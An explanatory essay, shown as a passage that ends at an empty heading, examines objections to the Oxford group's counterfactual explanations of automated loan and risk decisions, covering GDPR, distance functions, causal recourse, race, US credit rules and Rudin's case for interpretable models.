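# Objections to the Oxford Group's Counterfactual Explanations of Automated Decisions

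## What the Oxford group proposed

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states a small change in a person's data that would have led the system to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give these explanations to the people their systems make decisions about. Sandra Wachter is a legal scholar, Brent Mittelstadt an ethicist and Chris Russell a specialist in machine learning. When they wrote the paper, Wachter and Mittelstadt worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and Russell at the University of Surrey; all three also had posts at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The Oxford Internet Institute announced their joint programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies two years later, in *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies* (2019).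 The collaboration continues, and Wachter (2026), in *Hiring a post doc (36 months+) in governance of emergent tech*, invited researchers to work with her at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany and with Mittelstadt and Russell at Oxford.

The paper uses a loan as its example. A lender holds several items of data about an applicant, called features, such as income and length of employment. The lender's software feeds the features into a model, a formula whose settings a computer has fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model returns a score, and the lender refuses the loan if the score is too low. The model is a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret, and many models are both. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that the leading neural networks of the time had more than ten million adjustable parameters, while human working memory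 holds about seven items, so a full account of the calculation might mean nothing to the applicant even if the lender were willing to publish it. They proposed that the lender instead give a very short explanation, such as that the applicant earned £30,000 and was refused the loan, but would have got it with an income of £45,000.

In the general form of the definition, the model returned a certain score because certain features had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those features had had other values and all else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible. The group took this idea of a "closest possible world" from analytic philosophy, along with the point that such a statement can explain a belief without justifying it. If somebody trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, it is true that he would not have trusted her under another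 star sign, and this explains his belief, although star signs have no bearing on trustworthiness. A counterfactual explanation likewise describes what the model's output depends on, and it can be accurate even when the model is wrong about the world.

### The case for explaining without disclosure

The Oxford group started with three aims a person might have in seeking an explanation of an automated decision about them: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a better result in future. The group argued that none of these aims requires showing anyone the model's internal logic.

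The argument is most persuasive on contesting decisions. European data protection law lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but on the group's reading it does not oblige an organisation to say which data mattered. Someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of entries. If a counterfactual mentions income, the applicant knows to check the income figure first, and has a case if the lender recorded it wrongly. It might be desirable to know why the model gives weight to income, but the applicant can make this complaint without knowing.

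For the third aim, the Oxford group compared counterfactuals with the usual method of the time, which was to fit a surrogate model, a simpler imitation of the black box that is accurate only near the case in question. They likened the difficulty to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing works well for a short trip but poorly for a long one, since the road may double back. They also gave a numerical example, using a curve with a single input and asking which input would lower the score to −10. One straight-line approximation gave −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. Another gave roughly 0.9, which was a local peak. The counterfactual gave 2.15, which was correct. They had picked a question that suits counterfactuals, and they granted that the two methods are generally not comparable, since a person who wants to know how the score responds to small changes learns little from a counterfactual.

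Lenders also resist disclosure because it could reveal trade secrets, expose other people's data or help applicants game the system. A counterfactual reveals only a few dependencies between features and decision, so the group hoped it would bridge the gap between lenders' and applicants' interests, a gap that had stood in the way of a legal right to explanation. They added that there should be reasonable limits on how many counterfactuals an organisation must provide. This condition is in slight tension with their advice to offer a varied set, because each additional counterfactual discloses a little more of the model.

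### The GDPR and "unconditional" explanations

The proposal also responded to a legal dispute. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt had already argued, in a 2017 paper with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that it contained no binding right to one, and the counterfactuals paper took the same position. The regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only once, in Recital 71, and recitals are not binding. Article 22 is binding and gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, but it does not mention explanation. Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the authors took to mean a general overview of the system that a privacy notice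 could supply before any decision is made.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan reported that the Article 29 Working Party, the body then charged with interpreting EU data protection law, had concluded that the GDPR requires explanations of specific decisions at a minimum. Wachter and colleagues cited the working party's guidelines for the opposite view, quoting a passage that calls for information about the consequences of processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". They also called the guidelines very ambiguous, which seems fair, and the EU's courts had not yet ruled on the question.

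Even a binding right would have been narrow. Article 22 covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so an organisation might escape it by putting a person somewhere in the process. The Oxford group therefore called its proposed explanations "unconditional". The group wanted organisations to explain both favourable and unfavourable decisions whenever the person affected asks, whether or not a human took part and however large or small the effects. "Unconditional" describes who is entitled to an explanation and does not mean that the advice in one holds under all conditions.

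### How the search works

A lender trains a model by adjusting the model's internal weights until its scores fit the records. Wachter and colleagues turned this procedure around: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data until the score changes. The search looks for the data that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's real data, one number for each feature.
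- x′ is the candidate counterfactual, the same list with some numbers altered.
- f is the trained model, so f(x′) is the score that the altered data would receive.
- y′ is the target score, for instance the lowest at which the lender approves.
- d(x, x′) is the distance function, which measures how large the alteration is.
- λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how heavily a missed target counts against a large alteration.

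The search starts from random values of x′ and a given λ. An optimiser, the same kind of program that trains neural networks, then changes x′ step by step to reduce the sum. While λ is small, missing the target adds little to the sum, so the best x′ stays close to the applicant's real data and does not reverse the decision. The program therefore raises λ and solves again, repeating this until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The result is the smallest change the program could find that reaches the target.

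The search may not find the smallest possible change, because an optimiser can settle in a local minimum, a point lower than those nearby but not the lowest overall. The Oxford group therefore ran the search from several random starts and kept the best result. The other results can also serve as alternative counterfactuals for the same person. Running the search requires access to the model, which the lender has and the applicant does not.

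Much depends on d. In the accepted version of the paper it is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To find it, take the median of the feature across the dataset, note how far each person lies from that median in either direction, and take the median of those distances. Suppose that five people earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £60,000. The median is £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, zero, £10,000 and £30,000, and their median is £10,000. A rise from £30,000 to £45,000 therefore counts as 1.5. If the median absolute deviation for time in the current job is two years, then three more years in the job count as 1.5 as well.

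The division puts pounds and years on one scale, and a given change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person. The standard deviation would have a similar effect, but a few very high earners can inflate it, whereas they barely change a median.

The plain sum of absolute changes has a different purpose, to keep the number of altered features low. Suppose the applicant needs 10 more points, one unit of income (£10,000 in the example above) adds 10 points, and one unit of time in the job adds 5. Changing income alone gives the smallest sum, 1, because gaining a point through time in the job takes twice as large a change. If the changes are squared before they are added, income alone still gives 1, but 0.8 units of income together with 0.4 units of time in the job also adds 10 points and gives only 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. Squaring makes small changes count for very little,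 so the search spreads them over many features and the applicant receives a long list of minor adjustments. The absolute sum tends to produce one or two items that fit in a sentence. The Oxford group called its formula a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task, and in its trial on law students' grades the formula left more features unchanged than squared distances did.

They also tried it on medical data, with a small neural network that estimates the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They asked what would have to differ for a woman's risk score to be 0.5, and limited each feature to the range found in the training data so that the search could not propose impossible values. For one woman the answer was a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, which gave a score of 0.51. For another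 it was a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 together with an insulin level of 160.5. These are readable statements of what the score depended on, but the formula does not show how a patient would reach such an insulin level.

### Limits the authors stated

The method uses no causal model, meaning an account of how changing one feature changes others. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they were naively assuming features to be independent, and they gave three reasons. First, counterfactuals can help people check their data for mistakes, which tend to be independent. A clerk who mistypes an income, for example, does not change the date of birth by doing so. Second, accurate causal models are very hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay person. An organisation would have to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, perhaps to no purpose.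 Third, they wanted to show how much can be done with minimal assumptions, though they accepted that experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, might still benefit from a causal model.

The point about mistakes is good but supports only the second of the three aims. A person who follows the advice is changing their circumstances rather than correcting a record, and in that case the features do change together. The Oxford group recognised that someone who raises their income by changing career may also alter other features, and so may not get the promised result. They replied that a counterfactual can cover several changes at once, and that even one that fails as guidance still identifies the data that influenced the earlier decision.

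A single counterfactual may also be unhelpful, since it may name a correct fact that the person cannot change. The authors therefore recommended offering several. A counterfactual also does not guarantee that exceeding the value it gives will change the decision. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?* (2018), an interview with all three authors, Mittelstadt described a loan applicant on £30,000 who learns that £35,000 would have been enough. The applicant might conclude that any higher income guarantees the loan, and then be refused at over £40,000 because of a change in tax bracket.

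The Oxford group made only limited claims about discrimination. If the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But a counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies, so one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part. The group wrote that large-scale statistical analysis is better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions are. They added that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works as a whole, and that research into more general forms of interpretability should continue.

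None of this held back adoption. *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a case study the University of Oxford submitted to the UK's national research assessment, lists Google, IBM, Accenture and Vodafone among the companies that built counterfactual explanations into their products. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), a study of language models, still uses the 2017 distance function.

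## Hidden assumptions about applicants' lives and choices

To follow a counterfactual explanation, a person has to change their data by doing something, such as changing jobs, repaying a card or waiting a year. The first objection to the Oxford proposal concerns this step. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued that a lender choosing which features to mention has to make assumptions about the applicant's life, most of which it cannot check.

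Barocas and colleagues made their argument about two kinds of explanation, which they called "feature-highlighting explanations". Counterfactuals were fairly new, but US credit law had long required lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, meaning the main factors behind it. With both, the lender does not disclose the model and points the applicant to a few features out of what may be a very large number.

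### Near misses and gravest deficiencies

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the regulation. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, and it may not merely cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. Under the official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The agency does not require a specific number of reasons, but it thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

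These duties still apply in 2026, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on them. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that they could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). It withdrew that circular, and a later one on the same notices, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It then amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the notices.

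The official interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant is 6 points short of a loan. She has 5 points for credit history, where people who just passed average 30, and 32 points for income, where they average 38. The notice would list credit history first. A counterfactual might mention only income, if a raise worth 6 points is the smallest change that reverses the decision. She would then know a quick way to get the loan, but not that she fell much further short on credit history.

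Barocas and colleagues link the two methods to different ideas of what a lender owes people. Principal reasons are closer to a justification, which applicants deserve whether or not they can use it, while counterfactuals are guidance for the next application. Barocas and colleagues saw no natural way to choose between the methods, and observed that people who adopt one rarely discuss the choice.

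There is a good argument on the counterfactual side, however. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, compared counterfactuals with importance weights, which divide a model's score among its features. In one of their examples three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, can each be 0 or 1, and the system gives a positive decision if this score is at least 1:

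A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

When all three features are 1, the score is 22. A popular method called SHAP adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each, which gives A₁, A₂ and A₃ weights of 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest weight, yet it never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is 1, the score is at least 1 without A₃, and if both are 0, the score is 0 whatever A₃ is. The counterfactual explanation is A₁ and A₂ together, because the decision reverses only when both are set to 0.

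A lender that ranks factors by their shortfalls could make the same mistake if its model combines features in this way. So counterfactuals have an advantage in describing what a decision depended on. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that counterfactuals describe causes inside the computer system, not necessarily causes in the outside world, where the applicant has to act.

### From features to actions

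Sometimes the action is obvious. Someone who needs fewer lines of credit can cancel a card. But "increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding another job, and these have different effects on the applicant's other data.

In the scoring example used earlier, £10,000 of income added 10 points and two years in the job added 5. Suppose an applicant with four years in her job is 10 points short, and the lender tells her that £10,000 more income would have been enough. She finds a new job that pays £10,000 more. The income adds 10 points, but her time in the job falls from four years to zero, which takes away 10, so the raise is too small and the lender refuses her again. The lender's figure would also have been wrong if she had stayed in her old job for two more years, because she would have gained 5 points and needed a raise of only £5,000.

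Barocas and colleagues gave a version of this example without the numbers and added that advice should depend on how long each change takes. If a $5,000 raise requires six months of gruelling work, and six more months in the job would also secure the loan, the applicant may as well wait. An applicant who needs the money now and has a better job offer may do better to take the offer. They also saw gaming as part of the same problem, because a lender that recommends changing a feature has a particular way of doing so in mind, and applicants may find others.

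Computer scientists have offered two main replies. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu proposed the first, "actionable recourse", in 2019. The lender specifies which features a person can change and in which direction, so that nobody is told to become younger, and the program looks for the easiest of the remaining changes. This removes impossible advice, but it would not have helped the applicant above, because earning £10,000 more was possible.

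Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera went further and argued that the program should search over actions instead of feature values. The program would then need a causal model to work out how each action affects all the features. In the example, the model would include the rule that a new job resets time in the job to zero, and the lender would tell the applicant that a new job must pay £20,000 more. This fully answers the objection if the causal model is right. The rule about new jobs is easy to write down, but a lender rarely knows how a training course would affect a particular person's income. Karimi and other colleagues proved in 2020 that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true causal equations, and proposed methods for finding actions with a high probability of success instead. The Oxford group therefore had a fair reason to leave causal models out, but without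 one, a counterfactual about income is weaker advice than it sounds.

### What counts as a small change

The second assumption is that the spread of values in a dataset can show which changes are small. The Oxford formula divides each change by how much that feature typically varies, so whether a change counts as small depends on who else is in the data. Barocas and colleagues imagined one lender whose scaling makes a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income and another whose scaling makes it equivalent to $10,000. This could easily happen, for example if time in the job had a median absolute deviation of two years at both lenders, while income had one of $10,000 at the first and $20,000 at the second.

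Suppose an applicant could get the loan from either lender with $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. For the first lender, $8,000 counts as 1.6 years, so a year is the smaller change and the lender advises her to wait. For the second, $8,000 counts as 0.8 years, so the lender advises her to earn more. Both lenders would make the same decision about her under the same conditions. Their advice differs because the second lender's customers have more varied incomes, which has nothing to do with how hard it would be for her to get a raise.

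Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in their trial on law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade-point average, then searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. The first student had an exam score of 30.5, a grade-point average of 3.3 and a prediction slightly below average. With ordinary Euclidean distance on the raw numbers, the search returned an exam score of 31.2 and a grade-point average of 4.4, which is above the usual American maximum of 4.0. Grade-point averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so a rise of 1.1 counted as a small change even though it is a large one. When the group divided each feature by its standard deviation, the search returned an exam score of 33.0 and left the grade-point average at 3.3.

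Rescaling changed the advice for the same student and model from mostly improving grades to improving only the exam result. The group regarded the first answer as an artefact and the rescaling as a correction, and the second answer is more sensible. But a standard deviation measures how much students differ from one another, not how much work a student must do to gain a point.

Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure distance by the money, effort or time a change really takes. That differs from person to person, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also pointed out, so no single formula can measure it. Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan proposed letting people rule out certain changes, though applicants may not be able to list everything that matters. Another reply is to offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, as the Oxford group had recommended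 from the start. In 2019 Chris Russell published a method for this, in which the program searches again with limits on the changes it has already proposed. If both lenders in the example offered both options, the difference in their scaling would no longer affect the applicant. Offering several counterfactuals seems the most practical reply, because applicants can judge for themselves how much each change would demand of them.

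### Other goals and other outcomes

An applicant also has aims besides getting the loan. Someone about to move to a job with better health insurance would be unwise to turn it down because a lender recommended staying longer in the current one. Conversely, a higher income improves much else in a person's life, so it may be worth pursuing even when the lender's formula ranks another change first. Giving applicants several counterfactuals helps here too.

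Counterfactual explanations help less with features that the lender leaves out of them. If a lender tells a woman to raise her income and reduce her debt, she may change jobs for higher pay, not knowing that time in the job also counts. A Colorado law may partly fill this gap. From 1 January 2027, banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. A customer who sees time in the job among that data at least knows to ask about it.

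The last assumption is that the model is monotonic in the feature an applicant is told to change, meaning that moving it in the recommended direction never makes approval less likely. Advice to increase something is safe only if this holds. Barocas and colleagues described a model that favours people with two to four years in their job and marks down those with five or more. People seldom hit a recommended value exactly, so with such a model they risk overshooting, like the loan applicant in Mittelstadt's tax-bracket example. Principal reasons have the same problem, because an applicant who reads only "length of employment" may not know whether it was too short or too long. A lender can train its model under a constraint that keeps it monotonic, but this gives up part of the appeal of counterfactuals, which was that they worked with any model.

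Lenders also decide what interest rate to charge, not just whether to lend. A borrower who will accept only a low rate learns nothing useful from a counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan, and may not realise that a better rate was available. The Oxford formula can accommodate this if the target score is set to one that earns a particular rate, but somebody has to choose that target. The authors also worry that lenders retrain their models while applicants are still following the advice, which raises separate questions about how long an explanation stays true.

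### Decisions that turn on race

A search for easy changes can miss the feature that mattered most. Suppose a model deducts 20 points from everyone of a certain race, and an applicant from that group falls 10 points short. He could truthfully be told, "You would have got the loan with £10,000 more income," though he would also have passed by 10 points without the deduction. Barocas and colleagues warned that a counterfactual could in this way hide that a decision depended on race and persuade the applicant that he had controlled the outcome. An explanation that lists the principal reasons ought to be better at revealing such a feature, since the CFPB does not let lenders omit any principal reason.

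Wachter and colleagues conceded that a model may still use race even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their law-school trial, the search at first produced counterfactuals that gave the first two students race values of −0.65 and 2.02, although race was coded only as 0 or 1. After they restricted race to 0 and 1, no counterfactual changed a student's race, which they described as a coincidence.

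The later formula, which uses the median absolute deviation, divides by zero if more than half the people in a dataset have the same value for race, because the deviation is then zero. The lender must then choose its own scale for race, and a large enough penalty on changing race will keep it out of every explanation. Actionable recourse excludes features in this way on purpose. Fernández-Loría and colleagues showed how to give a change of gender an infinite cost, so that a man at risk of a heart attack would receive advice about his daily habits and not about being male. This is sensible for a patient, but a lender that treats race the same way will never mention race in its explanations.

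An obvious remedy is for the lender to check separately whether changing only the applicant's race changes the decision. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubted that such a check makes sense. They considered the claim that a woman called Nora, who was refused a mortgage, would have received it had she not been Latina. To judge this, we have to imagine Nora with a different race and everything else the same, and whether we can do so depends on what race is. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and relations of power made racial categories what they are, and on that view one could not change Nora's race and leave her life as it was. The check fits best with the view that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart rejected as scientifically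 outdated.

Kasirzadeh and Smart added that similarity between possible worlds is vague. One person might think that in the closest world where Nora is not Latina, she has the same income and address. Another might expect both to differ, and the two could reach opposite verdicts. Kasirzadeh and Smart did not rule out using such counterfactuals, but they asked designers to state which conception of race they had adopted, what they had held fixed and why.

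Their argument is strong against claims about Nora but weaker against claims about the software. A lender can change the entry for race in a file, run the model again and get a definite result. But this test reveals very little, because a model that never receives race as a feature will always pass, even if it relies on postcodes or schools that are closely correlated with race.

Statistical comparison of groups can find such patterns, and the Oxford group recommended it, but US regulators are now moving away from it. The amended Regulation B removes disparate impact, the principle that a lending practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups, whatever the lender intended. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the CFPB will no longer use such analyses under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.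 The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. If the rule survives, explanations to individual applicants will matter more as evidence of discrimination, and counterfactuals that concentrate on easy changes are badly suited to providing it.

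### Intrusion, power and disclosure

A lender could try to meet these objections by learning more about its applicants. It could give better advice about changing jobs if it knew whether someone was ill, had a new baby or planned to return to college. Barocas and colleagues called this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would invade people's privacy to respect their choices. If lenders read social media, people might also start choosing their friends with their credit in mind. Barocas and colleagues acknowledged that we tell lawyers private things and let them decide matters for us without feeling less free. But lenders generally don't have a lawyer's legal duty to act in the client's interest.

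Whoever selects the explanation has some power over what the applicant does next. A lender could choose the target interest rate that suits the borrower, or it could choose the one most profitable for itself and explain only how to reach that rate. The explanation would be true either way, and the borrower could not tell how the lender had chosen the rate.

Offering more counterfactuals reduces this power but reveals more of the model. Suppose a lender scores applicants using only a weighted sum of income and years in the job. It tells an applicant that $8,000 more income or one more year would have been just enough. Each option is a point on the boundary between refusal and approval. Two points fix a straight line, so the applicant can now work out the lender's decision for any combination of income and time in the job. With 20 features, it would take 20 suitable points, which five applicants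 could collect by pooling four counterfactuals each. A complicated model would take many more, but an interactive tool for trying out changes could supply them. Barocas and colleagues therefore expected firms that worry about trade secrets or gaming to restrict the most useful kinds of explanation. The Oxford group proposed limiting the number of counterfactuals, but the lender would still decide which ones to give.

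The paper proposes three remedies. It argues that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law should require this. Disclosure would cost little and reveal little of the model. In the earlier example, one lender would have to reveal that it counts a year in the job as $5,000, and the other that it counts a year as $10,000. Applicants could then discount the advice accordingly. The CFPB currently accepts various methods of choosing reasons.

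A more ambitious idea is to place lenders under a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's, to explain decisions in the applicant's best interests. This addresses the problem of power directly, but the duty would be awkward for a company that profits from the loans it recommends. The authors also called for research into what people do after they receive an explanation, beginning with records of how earlier applicants in similar positions eventually succeeded. Such records would show which changes people manage in practice. Researchers would need to follow unsuccessful applicants as well, since a route that worked for some may have failed for many others.

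## Rudin's argument for interpretable models instead

All of these remedies keep the black box model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations making decisions with serious effects on people's lives should instead use interpretable models, which people can follow from the data to the result. What people can follow differs between fields, so she did not offer a single definition of "interpretable". For records like a loan file, an interpretable model is usually one that uses few features in a simple way, such as a short list of rules or a table of points.

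### Explanations that do not match the model

Rudin objected mainly to surrogate models. If a surrogate matched the black box everywhere, the organisation could use it instead of the black box, so a surrogate needed only as an explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in about one case in ten, and the people who receive its explanations cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

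A surrogate can also match the black box's results while calculating them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS does not appear to be linear, and Rudin thought it entirely possible that it depends on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, telling someone that they got their score "because you are black" would misdescribe the calculation, though the scores could still affect racial groups unequally.

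The Oxford group agreed with much of this. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compared surrogates to Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can use it safely, but a lay person may mistake it for a description of the whole system. As a remedy, they wanted researchers to develop interactive explanations that help people question and contest decisions. Unlike Rudin, they did not ask organisations to give up complicated models.

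The objection about surrogates does not apply to counterfactuals, because the Oxford search runs on the lender's real model, not an approximation of it. The lender can enter the altered data and confirm the result. If the model approves the applicant at £45,000, the explanation is true of that model for that input.

Rudin also objected that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out too much, and counterfactuals are more vulnerable to this objection. Her example was the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that a classifier relied on. The map explaining why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. A counterfactual is more informative, but it describes the model at only two points, the applicant's real data and the altered data.

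### Rudin's objections to counterfactuals

Rudin discussed counterfactuals in an appendix. She imagined an applicant who could get a loan by cutting her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender does not know which is easier for the applicant, as Barocas and colleagues also objected, but it can offer her both. Rudin added that how hard each option is can change while the applicant is following the advice. She may choose the better-paid job and discover after some months that nobody will hire her at that salary. By then her debts and savings have probably changed too, so the original options are out of date.

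Her other objection concerns facts that are not in the database. COMPAS scores do not account for how serious the current charge is, so a judge has to factor that in separately, and Rudin suspected that many judges do not know it is missing. With a black box, it is hard to tell how much such a fact should change the estimate. A loan officer would have the same difficulty with an applicant who is about to inherit money. A counterfactual about $1,000 of debt shows that the applicant came close to approval, but not how much weight to give the inheritance.

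A published table of points would deal with these objections better than a counterfactual can. The earlier applicant moves to a job paying £10,000 more and is refused again because she loses the points for her time in her old job. With the table, she could see that a new job would have to pay £20,000 more. The lender would not need a causal model, because she already knows how a new job would affect her record. If she did not get the job, she could do the sum again.

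This works only if the lender publishes the table, and an interpretable model can be kept secret. COMPAS may be an example. Rudin wrote that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if its owner disclosed it.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Lenders would have a good reason to keep black boxes if simpler models made many more mistakes. Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for data whose features already mean something, such as age or income. Her best-known evidence is a model with three rules, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

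- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

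A program called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a fourth rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them in advance. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

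Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it may not be very complicated, so the comparison does not test a simple model against a complex product of machine learning. The Broward County result does show that a court can pay for a secret score that is no more accurate than three free rules. Rudin cited other studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning predicted reoffending about equally well.

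The shorter model's inputs are also easier to check for mistakes. If clerks enter 130 items per file, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that a file contains at least one error is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A counterfactual would direct the defendant to one or two of those items. Under the three rules, he would have only his age, sex and number of offences to check.

A second test came from credit scoring, where the company FICO ran a competition in 2018. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, black boxes had no advantage on FICO's data, and her team won a prize with an interpretable model that added up separate contributions from the features. She also described a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the researchers gained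 more from using a model they could read, because it helped them find and correct errors in the data.

Rudin had a theoretical reason to expect such results, based on predictive multiplicity. With limited data, there is rarely one clearly best model. Many models may come within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy but make different predictions about individual people. Statisticians call this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argued that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simple function can approximate well, so there is probably an interpretable model about as accurate as the rest.

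The argument depends on the word "probably", since a large collection could consist entirely of complicated models. Rudin presented it as a theory and acknowledged that a simple and accurate model may be hard to find even where one exists. Multiplicity also raises a problem that interpretability does not solve. If two equally accurate tables of points disagree about an applicant, she can follow every step of the one that refused her and still not know why the lender chose it. Rudin regarded having a choice of models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them.

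The size of the accuracy gap depends on the task. Rudin accepted that deep learning brought major gains with images and speech, where the raw data are pixels and sound waves. But she pointed to interpretable image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and are roughly as accurate as the networks they came from. Her evidence on loans is encouraging but dates from 2018 or earlier, and a lender would have to build an interpretable model and test it against its current one to learn how the two compare.

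### Two proposed mandates

Rudin suggested two ways in which the law could bring this about. The stronger would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. She thought this could rule out commercial models for predicting reoffending and possibly some for credit scoring, but warned that applying it too broadly might drive companies away from useful work. The weaker would require an organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

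The weaker mandate, a reporting duty, seems easier to enforce than a ban. A regulator applying a ban would have to decide what counts as equal performance and who must look for an interpretable alternative. A reporting duty at least obliges the organisation to try to build one, although a company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to try hard. Rudin's answer was that a careless attempt would invite public criticism.

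Both mandates threaten companies that profit from secrecy. Rudin suggested paying developers a lump sum to build a model and release it publicly. She answered the worry that applicants would game a published model by arguing that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score has become a better borrower. This is convincing for paying off debts, but less so for features that only correlate with repayment, which an applicant could change without becoming more reliable.

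### Why interpretable models may still need counterfactuals

People can read some counterfactuals directly from an interpretable model. Under the three rules, a man of 19 with no prior offences would get a better prediction if he were 21 or a woman. He understands the decision completely but can do nothing about it except wait, so an interpretable model does not guarantee recourse.

With longer models, finding the right change takes some work. Rudin described a lender that refuses a loan if any one of these conditions holds:

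- The applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, meaning a credit account that went wrong.
- The applicant has at least four bad past trades.
- The applicant has a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

Rudin wrote that even if the list ran to hundreds of conditions, the lender would need to show an applicant only one that applied to her, because any one is enough to explain a refusal. But removing that one may not be enough to get the loan. Suppose an applicant meets the first and third conditions, and the lender shows her only the third. She reduces her percentage of delinquent trades, applies again and is refused because her credit history is still too short. A counterfactual would have covered both conditions. The Oxford group's idea is therefore still useful without a black box, and a lender could search for counterfactuals using an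 interpretable model.

### Understanding before recourse

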